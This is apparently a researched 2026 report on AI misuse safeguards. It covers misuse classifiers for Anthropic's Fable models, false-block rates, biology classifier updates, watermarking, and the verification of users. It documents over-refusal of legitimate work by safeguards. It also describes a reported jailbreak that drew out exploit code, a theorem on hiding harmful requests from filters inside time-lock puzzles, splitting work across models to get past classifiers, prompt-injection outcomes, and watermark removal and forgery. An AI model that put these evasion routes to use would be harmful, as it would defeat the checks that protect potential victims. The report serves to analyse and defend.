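| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block for now |
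| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic says that defenders regularly use some of what is in the prohibited class, such as techniques for evading detection, but that it blocks them anyway because they help attackers far more than defenders. For high-risk dual use, it says that the good and bad cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier doesn't have that information about the actor, so Fable 5 blocks all high-risk dual use until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

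One of the boundaries, between high-risk and low-risk software flaws, depends on whether other widely available models could find the flaw, rather than on the content itself. When a competitor releases a stronger model, the same request can move from one class to the other, so Anthropic has to keep redrawing the boundary.

The classes also affect how to read Anthropic's error figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". A count based on this definition would leave out a penetration tester with a signed contract whose request Fable 5 rejects, because the classifier did what Anthropic intended. The request was still legitimate, so this report calls the rejection a false block.

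### The enlarged safety margin and the reported bypass

Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this the *safety margin*. The margin overlaps heavily with low-risk dual use and includes some benign requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic made it much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

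The margin is a buffer against jailbreaks, many of which unlock only one narrow behaviour. If the blocked area is wider than the dangerous area, an attacker who gets slightly past the edge reaches only harmless material. The margin also affects people whose ordinary work falls within it. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had automatically rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic's later list classes incident response and log analysis as benign.

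The margin's first public test came within days of the launch, when Amazon researchers reported a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led to the export directive that took the model offline. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work that fell within the margin.

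Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this known technique, which the classifier was specifically trained to block, and not all harmful requests to Fable 5. Anthropic says the new classifier also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. If Anthropic's own account is right, the blocked behaviour was barely dangerous, and preventing it doesn't by itself justify interrupting more legitimate programming work. There may have been other good reasons for the change, since the government had acted on the report and others might copy a public bypass.

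### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with input from industry partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores are added to get the level:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available.
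- *Breadth* is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum, which reviewers can raise, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but not lower. Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. By this logic, the Amazon technique would also score at or near zero if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

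The scale is useful for deciding which reported jailbreaks to fix first, but it can't measure how many haven't been found or reported. It also lets a developer's judgement about rival models decide the grade, and the developer has an interest in finding that those models can do what the jailbroken model does.

### How often Fable 5 blocked harmless work

The fallback rates quoted for Fable 5 range from under 5% to nearly 100%, but they mostly measure different things. Anthropic's launch post says early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, which is the relevant figure for ordinary customers. The other figures come from test organisations, whose results *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collected in June.

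| Source | Out of what | Share refused or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All early sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests | About 8% |
| Artificial Analysis | Questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

A classifier can have a low overall block rate and still shut out everyone working in one field. If a field accounts for a share w of all sessions and the classifier blocks a fraction α of that field's sessions, the field adds w × α to the overall rate. For example, if biology made up 3% of sessions and the classifier blocked all of them, biology would add only 3 percentage points, and the overall rate could stay under 5%.

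Vals AI's scores show the same effect. The company scored Fable 5 once with refused questions passed to Opus 4.8, and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from 2nd place to 94th. That means Fable 5 refused about 75 questions that Opus 4.8 got right. It must have refused at least that many in total, and presumably more, since refused questions that Opus 4.8 got wrong don't add to the drop.

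Exam questions are useful for measuring false blocks because answering a published multiple-choice question gives an attacker little help. But they are unrepresentative, since hard science questions are far more common in tests than in customers' requests. The measurements also become outdated quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which tried harmless academic questions on the model with Opus 4.8 as a control, warns that the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and can change without any change to the model. All the figures in the table predate the July classifier and a large revision of the biology rules.

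### The biology update of August 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user significant help towards a biological weapon. It chose to use a crude classifier rather than delay the launch by weeks or months. On 7 August, it announced a more precise classifier in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to exempt benign uses in detail, taken comments from experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data from the new rules, and retrained the classifier.

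In Anthropic's testing, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. People asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework gained most, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

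This is roughly what we would expect from the split between removable and unavoidable errors. A question about a blood test is easy to tell apart from one about making a pathogen more dangerous, so better rules and training can stop the classifier from confusing them. The vaccine researcher and the attacker, however, send the same virology question about surface proteins, so some errors there are unavoidable. Anthropic gives similar examples: making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxic components of snake venom.

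Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no miss rate. The 85% shows that legitimate users gained a lot, but without a miss rate it is harder to tell whether attackers gained anything. They gained nothing if the classifier only became better at telling harmful questions from legitimate ones. If part of the improvement came from a looser boundary, a few more harmful requests may now get through.

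### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and is again the same model as its Mythos counterpart. Its system card reports a wider safety margin, because the model is better at hacking, but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both are possible if the classifier has become better at judging which requests are close to prohibited ones. Fable 5.1 also lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the reduction in cyber false positives at 60%, and that requests for exploits and penetration testing still went to Opus 4.8.

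Anthropic also published scores for both versions on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics-chip programming. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could nearly explain the gap, but Anthropic attributed it to tasks that triggered the cyber safeguards. None of the task areas is cybersecurity, so these interventions look like false blocks even by Anthropic's narrower definition. In its note, Anthropic called the safeguards "earlier, less precise" ones, so customers may have lost less than five points.

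The fallback also created a security risk. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an AI agent reading it will obey them. In one test with a strong attacker, the safeguards passed 64% of requests to a weaker model. Every successful attack came from those requests, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison is somewhat biased against the weaker model, because the classifier sends it the requests that look most like attacks. Still, a safeguard against malicious customers exposed customers whose agents could be hijacked, by sending their riskiest material to the model less able to resist it.

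The current version, Fable 5.2, keeps the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users. Organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields, as the only difference between the models. The June false-block rates shouldn't be applied to 5.2, because both the model and the classifiers have changed.

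### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

Better classifiers have so far meant fewer errors, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no fast filter can remove all the errors that don't come from real overlap.

The theorem concerns prompt filters that run significantly faster than the model they guard and have no access to its inner workings. For any sufficiently varied source G of innocent prompts, there exist a model M′ and a second source G′ whose prompts can make M′ produce harmful output, but which no such filter can tell apart from G. A filter that lets the innocent prompts through must therefore let the harmful ones through too.

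The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time, however many processors they use. The standard example asks for

r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q

and p and q are large secret primes. The person who made the puzzle knows p and q and can use them as a shortcut. Everyone else has to square a number t times, one step after another, or so cryptographers believe. Nobody has proved it, which is normal for assumptions in cryptography.

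The construction encrypts a harmful request so that the key is the answer to such a puzzle. It then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the seemingly random choices of an innocent-looking prompt. M′ has time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and follow it, but the filter runs out of time before it can detect the hidden request.

This complicates the division of a classifier's errors into real overlap and removable mistakes. The content contains the information needed to tell the two sources apart. A filter with unlimited time could extract it by solving the puzzle, but no amount of training would let a fast filter do so.

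However, the theorem proves only that such a model exists, and M′ is very odd. It is built to decode puzzles hidden in the wording of its prompts and obey what it finds, behaviour that Ball and colleagues acknowledge may be contrived. A developer that trains its model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests has no reason to build in this behaviour, and the theorem provides no method for attacking a model that lacks it. To show that a particular deployed filter fails, someone would have to show that the model behind it can be made to behave similarly.

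Deployed systems also don't meet the theorem's conditions. The exchange classifiers described above read answers as well as prompts, so they can detect a plainly harmful answer however well the attacker disguised the question. Linear probes read the model's activations, whereas the theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals. If M′ has to decrypt a harmful request before obeying it, a probe might detect the decrypted request, though nobody has proved that it would. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for filters that read answers, but it requires answers whose harmfulness is infeasible to compute. That condition might fit an elaborate business plan with a hidden bad effect better than instructions for a weapon.

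To answer the objection that their argument is contrived, Ball and colleagues cite a 2016 theft in which an attacker took more than $60 million on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a kind of flaw that had once seemed a theoretical curiosity. This precedent is a good reason not to promise that a filter will work for every possible model, but it doesn't show how likely a filter is to fail for any actual model. The best evidence of that is still how long skilled people take to get past the filter.

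### How much harder misuse becomes

Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that worked on all eight target questions, against separate request and answer classifiers. These took an average of 27 hours each, by the red-teamers' own estimate. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the paid programme found one against the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Fable 5 also withstood more than 1,000 hours of an external bug bounty before launch, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

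A successful jailbreak can also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the GPQA Diamond questions in the formats that two known attacks required. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore get worse help than a legitimate user, though the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

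Attackers can also get around Fable 5.1's classifiers by splitting the work between models, because the classifiers check only what the attacker sends to Fable 5.1. According to paddo, the firm Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 about 6,500 requests over 74 hours and could not get it to write a working exploit by itself. The firm got four working exploits when it also used a second, weaker model.

On a hosted service, a provider can promise that misuse will take more time, skill and money than without these safeguards, and that fewer people will manage it. Those who give up early are probably mostly the less capable attackers. The provider can't promise that nobody will succeed, and if a successful technique spreads, only the first attacker has to put in the hours of effort. More accurate classifiers would lower the miss rate further, but they would give no information about purpose. Even a classifier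 that sorted every cyber request correctly into Anthropic's four classes would treat a burglar and a bank's own penetration tester alike.

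## What can watermarks and provenance labels guarantee?

Watermarks and provenance labels give teachers, platforms or investigators evidence about where content came from, who then decide how to respond. Unlike refusals and classifiers, which act before content reaches a user, they apply to content that may already have spread, and they block nothing by themselves. An ordinary watermark counts as artifact-targeted because its evidence concerns the system that produced the content.

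### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time and often has several equally good choices. In Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the example is a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark uses many such choices to leave a pattern. The scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed in 2023 has four steps:

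1. The model scores every token in its vocabulary for how well it would fit next.
2. A function combines a secret key with the preceding tokens and uses the result to select a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, known as the green list.
3. The system slightly raises the scores of the green tokens.
4. The model picks a token at random, with higher scores more likely, and the steps repeat with a new green list.

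A detector with the key rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens in the text, without needing access to the model.

Let T be the number of tokens and g the number of green ones. A person who writes without knowing the key will hit the green list by chance a share γ of the time. We would therefore expect γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The test statistic, as *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets it out, is the surplus measured in standard deviations:

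**z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))**

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. An unmarked text would have about 100 by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

The operator can therefore choose the false-positive rate in advance by setting the threshold for z. The miss rate is harder to control. *BiMark* (2025) points out that it depends on the model's entropy, which measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread across possible next tokens. The miss rate also depends on text length. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the example, z is 2.1 for 50 tokens but 8.5 for 800.

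Google's SynthID-Text, used in Gemini since 2024 and adapted by Anthropic for Claude, draws several candidate tokens from the model's usual distribution, scores each one using the key, and runs a knockout tournament between them. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, explain that in its non-distortionary setting this leaves the distribution of any single answer unchanged. They tested that setting on two open models and found that it affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. On programming problems, it lowered the share of correct answers by about three percentage points for one model and had no measurable effect for the other.

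### Signed metadata and detectors that guess

Images and other files can also carry a signed label. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which camera makers and photo-editing software also use. The program that creates or edits a file writes a short record of what it did and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the record.

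A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a z-score, because there is practically no chance of one appearing by accident. But the label is stored alongside the picture and is easily lost. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the things that can remove it. A watermark in the pixels or words may survive some of these changes, though it usually provides less context, as OpenAI notes on a help page. OpenAI therefore uses both a label and a watermark on its images.

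Most commercial AI detectors use neither method. They look for statistical or stylistic signs of machine writing, so they work without the developer's help. The error bound for content-only rules applies to these detectors too, with human and AI texts in place of legitimate and malicious requests. As models write more like people, the two kinds of text overlap more and the unavoidable errors increase. A watermark avoids this by adding a difference that someone with the key can detect, even if the texts look the same to everyone else.

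### What a detected mark shows, and what a missing one shows

A positive result shows that a particular system probably produced or processed the text. Anthropic says its mark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". It also says the mark contains no information about the user. Nemecek and colleagues note that outsiders can't confirm this, because a provider that secretly gave each customer a different key could trace a text by checking which key matched. The mark also doesn't show why someone wanted the text or whether it is accurate, so a careful summary of a medical trial and a fabricated one would carry the same mark.

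A missing mark shows much less than a detected one. The text may come from another company's model, from a Claude model that didn't yet have a watermark, or from a model that someone runs outside any developer's service. It may also be too short for a watermark to be detected, or the author may have edited it heavily.

Nemecek and colleagues recently tested a watermark detector with its threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts. It caught 39% of marked passages of 200 tokens and 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens. Their detector used the plain average of the scores, and a trained detector might do better. On code, their detector did barely better than chance. Between a quarter and a third of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark because the model had so few real choices.

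OpenAI reports a higher rate for its own scheme. Its detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). The drop to 17% is large partly because one changed word affects more than one count. In a scheme where each green list depends on the four preceding tokens, a position keeps its original signal only if it and those four tokens are all unchanged. If random edits change a quarter of all tokens, about (3/4)^5, or 24%, of positions keep their signal, and the z-score in the earlier example would fall from 4.2 to about 1. Real edits tend to cluster, which leaves longer stretches intact.

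The table shows what these detection rates mean for someone checking a batch of texts. It uses two hypothetical mixes of texts and assumes a 1% false-positive rate throughout.

| Detection rate | Flagged text is marked, if half the pile is | Flagged text is marked, if 5% of the pile is | Unflagged text is marked, if half the pile is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (OpenAI, 200 tokens) | 99% | 81% | 17% |
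| 39% (SynthID-Text test, 200 tokens) | 98% | 67% | 38% |
| 17% (OpenAI, after edits) | 94% | 47% | 46% |

In the bottom row, 46% of the unflagged texts came from the marked model, so a clean result barely changes the odds. The third column matters for a teacher whose students rarely use AI. At a 1% false-positive rate, up to about half of the texts flagged for that teacher could be the work of innocent students. Raising the threshold to z = 4 would reduce the false-positive rate to about 1 in 30,000, but the detector would miss many more short passages.

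### Why no watermark can withstand every attacker

A *strong* watermark would be one that an attacker could not remove without noticeably damaging the content. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) proves that no such scheme exists if two assumptions hold:

- **A quality oracle.** The attacker can judge how good an output is as a response to the prompt.
- **A perturbation oracle.** The attacker has some way of making random changes to an output that preserve its quality with at least a certain probability.

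*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates the theorem with a further technical condition, which is roughly that a series of such changes can turn any acceptable output into any other. If all the conditions hold, a single general attack works against every scheme, for both text and images, without the key.

The assumptions are fairly plausible for ordinary prose, since many people can recognise a good essay and reword one. They are less plausible for content whose quality the attacker can't judge, such as a proof in an unfamiliar field. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the attack takes few resources. *Sandcastles in the Storm* reports that an attacker who aims for output of median quality reaches only about half of the achievable success rate.

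People who aren't trying to hide anything won't try to remove a watermark, so it can still help sort ordinary traffic. But it can't be the only safeguard against a determined propagandist.

### Forged marks and checks by outsiders

Someone could also forge a mark by adding it to text that the system never produced, which could make a genuine document look machine-made. With C2PA, a forger would need a private signing key that checkers trust. A typical text watermark uses the same secret key to embed and to detect, so anyone who could run the detector on their own could also forge the mark. This is a good reason for a provider to keep the key to itself and check texts on request. Nemecek and colleagues mention schemes in which a public key lets anyone verify a mark without being able to forge it.

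An outsider might also try to learn the pattern by studying a model's answers, an attack known as watermark stealing. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) studied the easier task of detecting, without the key, whether a model has a watermark at all. He applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The test makes the model repeat a short piece of text and then choose one of four words. A watermark should bias the choice in a consistent way for each piece of text.

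The test detected no watermark in any of ten configurations, though it did detect the one Desyatirikov had added to an open model. When he changed the open model's watermark so that it treated text in the prompt as already used, the mark stayed active but the test could no longer detect it. This could explain the negative results, but whether Claude's watermark works this way is unknown.

A redesigned test found a large shift in Fable's choices, 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and some versions more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the test's preset rules. Another model with no watermark also showed a shift as large as Fable's. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic added watermarks to the two Claude models and one of them developed a similar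 shift.

For now, outsiders depend on the provider's detector. Anthropic offers access to some businesses and to eligible organisations, such as regulators, police, the media, researchers and educational institutions. A university can apply, but Anthropic's examples don't include individual students, so a student who wanted to contest a result might have to rely on the university or Anthropic to repeat the check. Nemecek and colleagues report that no provider has published how it calibrates its detector or how often the detector is wrong across a whole population.

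### False accusations by detectors without a key

The best-known evidence of bias comes from a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, reports that the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and that 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers had an AI system improve the wording, the average fell to 11.6%, so AI help made the essays look more human to the detectors. Schnell warns that these figures may not apply to current detectors.

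A much larger study, *Style as a Confound* (2026), suggests that some of the problem remains. It ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Since the author and content stayed the same, a detector of AI authorship should have given both versions nearly the same score, but seven of the 13 changed their scores by a practically significant amount. Some detectors rated the edited version as more likely to be AI-written and others as less likely, so a writer can't protect themselves by adopting one style.

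Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested a long-standing complaint from autistic people that their writing is mistaken for AI output. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general forums. After they cut the posts to the same length, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small. The detector was old, and the researchers could only guess who was autistic from where they posted. The study supports the complaint but doesn't show how large the effect is for the detectors that schools use today.

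Even a small difference can matter when institutions check millions of texts. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. The rate was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino teenagers. These are the teenagers' own reports, and some accusations probably came from teachers' suspicions rather than detection software.

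These results don't carry over directly to watermarks. A watermark detector checks for a key, so plain or formulaic prose should not raise its score.

### When a correct detection harms an honest writer

Suppose a scholar writes an essay in Polish, asks Claude to translate it into English, and corrects the result line by line. The ideas and evidence are hers, but Claude chose most of the English words, so the essay carries the watermark. Or suppose a writer whose disability makes typing painful dictates rough notes and has Claude turn them into paragraphs. In both cases, a detector would correctly show that Claude was involved. If a journal or employer treats that result as proof of cheating, it punishes someone for help that its own rules may allow.

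A more accurate detector wouldn't prevent this, because people are drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct result. Whether the help was acceptable depends on the rules of the task and on what the writer contributed, and neither is in the text. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* likewise notes that some of the best uses of AI get the same watermark as an entirely machine-written list of productivity tips. It adds that someone who contributes almost nothing can still pass the check by disguising the text. Penalising every marked text would therefore fall hardest on people who saw no reason to hide their use of AI.

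Whether the watermark flags lightly proofread text is disputed. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, says that it flags text that Claude only proofread, which the EU law exempts from marking. Anthropic says that a few corrections to grammar and punctuation might leave too little signal to register. That seems right for light corrections to a short letter, but less so for a long report in which Claude rephrased many sentences. Without knowing the detector's threshold, it is hard to predict where between these two cases it would start flagging text.

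In 2024 OpenAI said it had built a text watermark but not released it, partly because marking text could stigmatise non-native speakers' use of AI as a writing aid. By October 2026 it was introducing one. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* attributes the change to European law and describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

A fairer policy would treat a detected mark as a reason to ask questions. The writer could then show drafts, notes or the conversation with the model, and the institution could check whether the writer used the model in a way it allows.

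### What the law requires

**European Union.** Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus changed the two compliance deadlines, both of which have now passed. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, dates the amendment to 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems that entered the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older ones had until 2 December 2026.

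A study for the European Commission (2026) lists the qualities that the Act expects of marking methods, including effectiveness, robustness and reliability. The near-chance results on code suggest that text watermarks can't yet meet this standard for every kind of output. About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice that commits them to provide detectors. The Act also requires visible disclosure for some deepfakes and for text on matters of public interest, though CEPA, a think tank, notes an exception for content that has had genuine human review or editorial control.

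The *California AI Transparency Act* (California Legislature, 2025) has applied since 2 August 2026 to generative AI systems with more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. It covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must offer a free tool that lets users check whether the provider's system made or altered something. They must also embed a hidden disclosure and offer users a visible one (Morgan Lewis, 2026). *California Assembly Bill 853* (California Legislature) requires large online platforms to detect standard provenance data from 1 January 2027. It also requires makers of cameras and other capture devices to offer a hidden disclosure on devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028.

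China's labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. The rules, translated as *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), distinguish explicit labels, which users can perceive, from implicit ones. The law firm Linklaters explains that the rules require implicit labels in a file's metadata, including the provider's name or code and a content number, but only encourage watermarks inside the content. A provider that records which account received each number could trace a file to a user, which an ordinary watermark doesn't allow. The rules forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal the labels, or to supply tools for doing so, according to Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content*.

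## What does verifying a user's identity and purpose establish?

Tracing a file or a request to an account helps an investigator only if the provider knows who holds the account. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to identify the holder, and trusted access programmes rely on these checks when they loosen content restrictions. Whether loosening the restrictions is safe depends on what the check established, and people use the word "verified" for at least four different facts.

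### Four facts behind the word "verified"

Suppose the vaccine researcher applies for fuller answers about surface proteins. The provider could try to establish some or all of the following:

- **Existence.** She is a real person with the name she gives. The usual evidence is a government photo ID and a live selfie.
- **Control.** The person using the account today is the person who passed the check. A password is weak evidence of this, and a physical security key is stronger.
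- **Affiliation.** She works for the laboratory she names. An email address at the laboratory's domain helps, and confirmation from the employer helps more.
- **Authorisation.** Someone entitled to approve this work has approved it. In biology that might be the laboratory's management, and in security testing it is the owner of the system under test.

One claim about a user can be true while another is false. Someone with a genuine passport can invent an employer, and a dismissed employee may still be able to log in. A penetration tester with a signed contract from one bank can use the same tools on another bank that hasn't agreed to be tested.

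Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes confirming that a user is a real person from confirming that this person controls the account. Identity proofing ties a real person to an account once, at enrolment, while a login credential protects the account at each later sign-in. A provider that does only identity proofing has good evidence of who opened the account but poor evidence of who is using it now.

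All four facts together still don't prove what the person will do next. The researcher may have planned an attack before she applied, or may come to want one later. She may also be honest but work for people who aren't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An identity check on one of those scientists would have found a real person with a real job and proper instructions.

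### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Fable 5 blocked high-risk dual-use cyber work for everyone, but Anthropic ran two programmes for defenders. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the Mythos models, and the Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) announced a revised, three-tier version of the latter programme, with Mythos included in every tier.

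| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits, building offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
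| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual needs a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the work.

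Red Team Access requires more evidence, which depends on the type of applicant. A company's own testing team must document the company's security programme, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and name its leader. The team must also show skill, for instance through testers' certifications, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An established testing firm needs only one proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work.

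Anthropic prefers links it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The requirements are fairly demanding about affiliation and skill but weaker on authorisation, because Anthropic receives a promise that a company approves its tests, not the approval for each test. The skill requirement also doesn't rule out capable attackers.

Applicants must also attest to security controls. For Defense Access, they must attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys (the credentials programs use to reach a model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, this tier will no longer allow long-lived keys and will require phishing-resistant login. The higher tiers also require company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Because the organisation itself vouches for these controls,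 their value depends partly on its honesty.

By default, approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting within the programme's rules. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval, and its clients may receive only finished work that its staff have reviewed. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to the model. A client who could prompt the model through the firm's account would be relying on the firm's verification without having been verified. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that would give clients this access.

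At every tier, the programme forbids extortion, election interference, physical damage, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data or devices. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious purpose, though this only stops people who state one. Other safeguards, including those for research biology, remain in place regardless of the cyber tier.

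Members must generally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally without retention. Anthropic still knows these customers' names but has less data to examine if something goes wrong.

The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. An applicant must show that it has permission to test systems of this kind and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company, since most defenders of such systems need only Defense Access. The help page doesn't name the agency or say whether it can veto an applicant.

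### OpenAI's programme and the hardware key

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that its two tiers date from 10 August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and is open to individuals. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and only organisations can apply.

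Anthropic offers its strongest models in every tier and varies only the safeguards, while OpenAI varies both the models and the safeguards. Blue members get fewer refusals on some general models, but the newest ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Red also gives access to models built for cyber work, though the most capable of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval. Even after OpenAI approves customers, they have to turn on the looser safeguards themselves.

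An organisation applies through a form, and the verification firm Persona contacts it to check the business. OpenAI then does its own check of eligibility and suitability, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Red customers must also enforce single sign-on, which routes every login through their own company's system. API access to GPT-6 Cyber normally works only from approved internet addresses.

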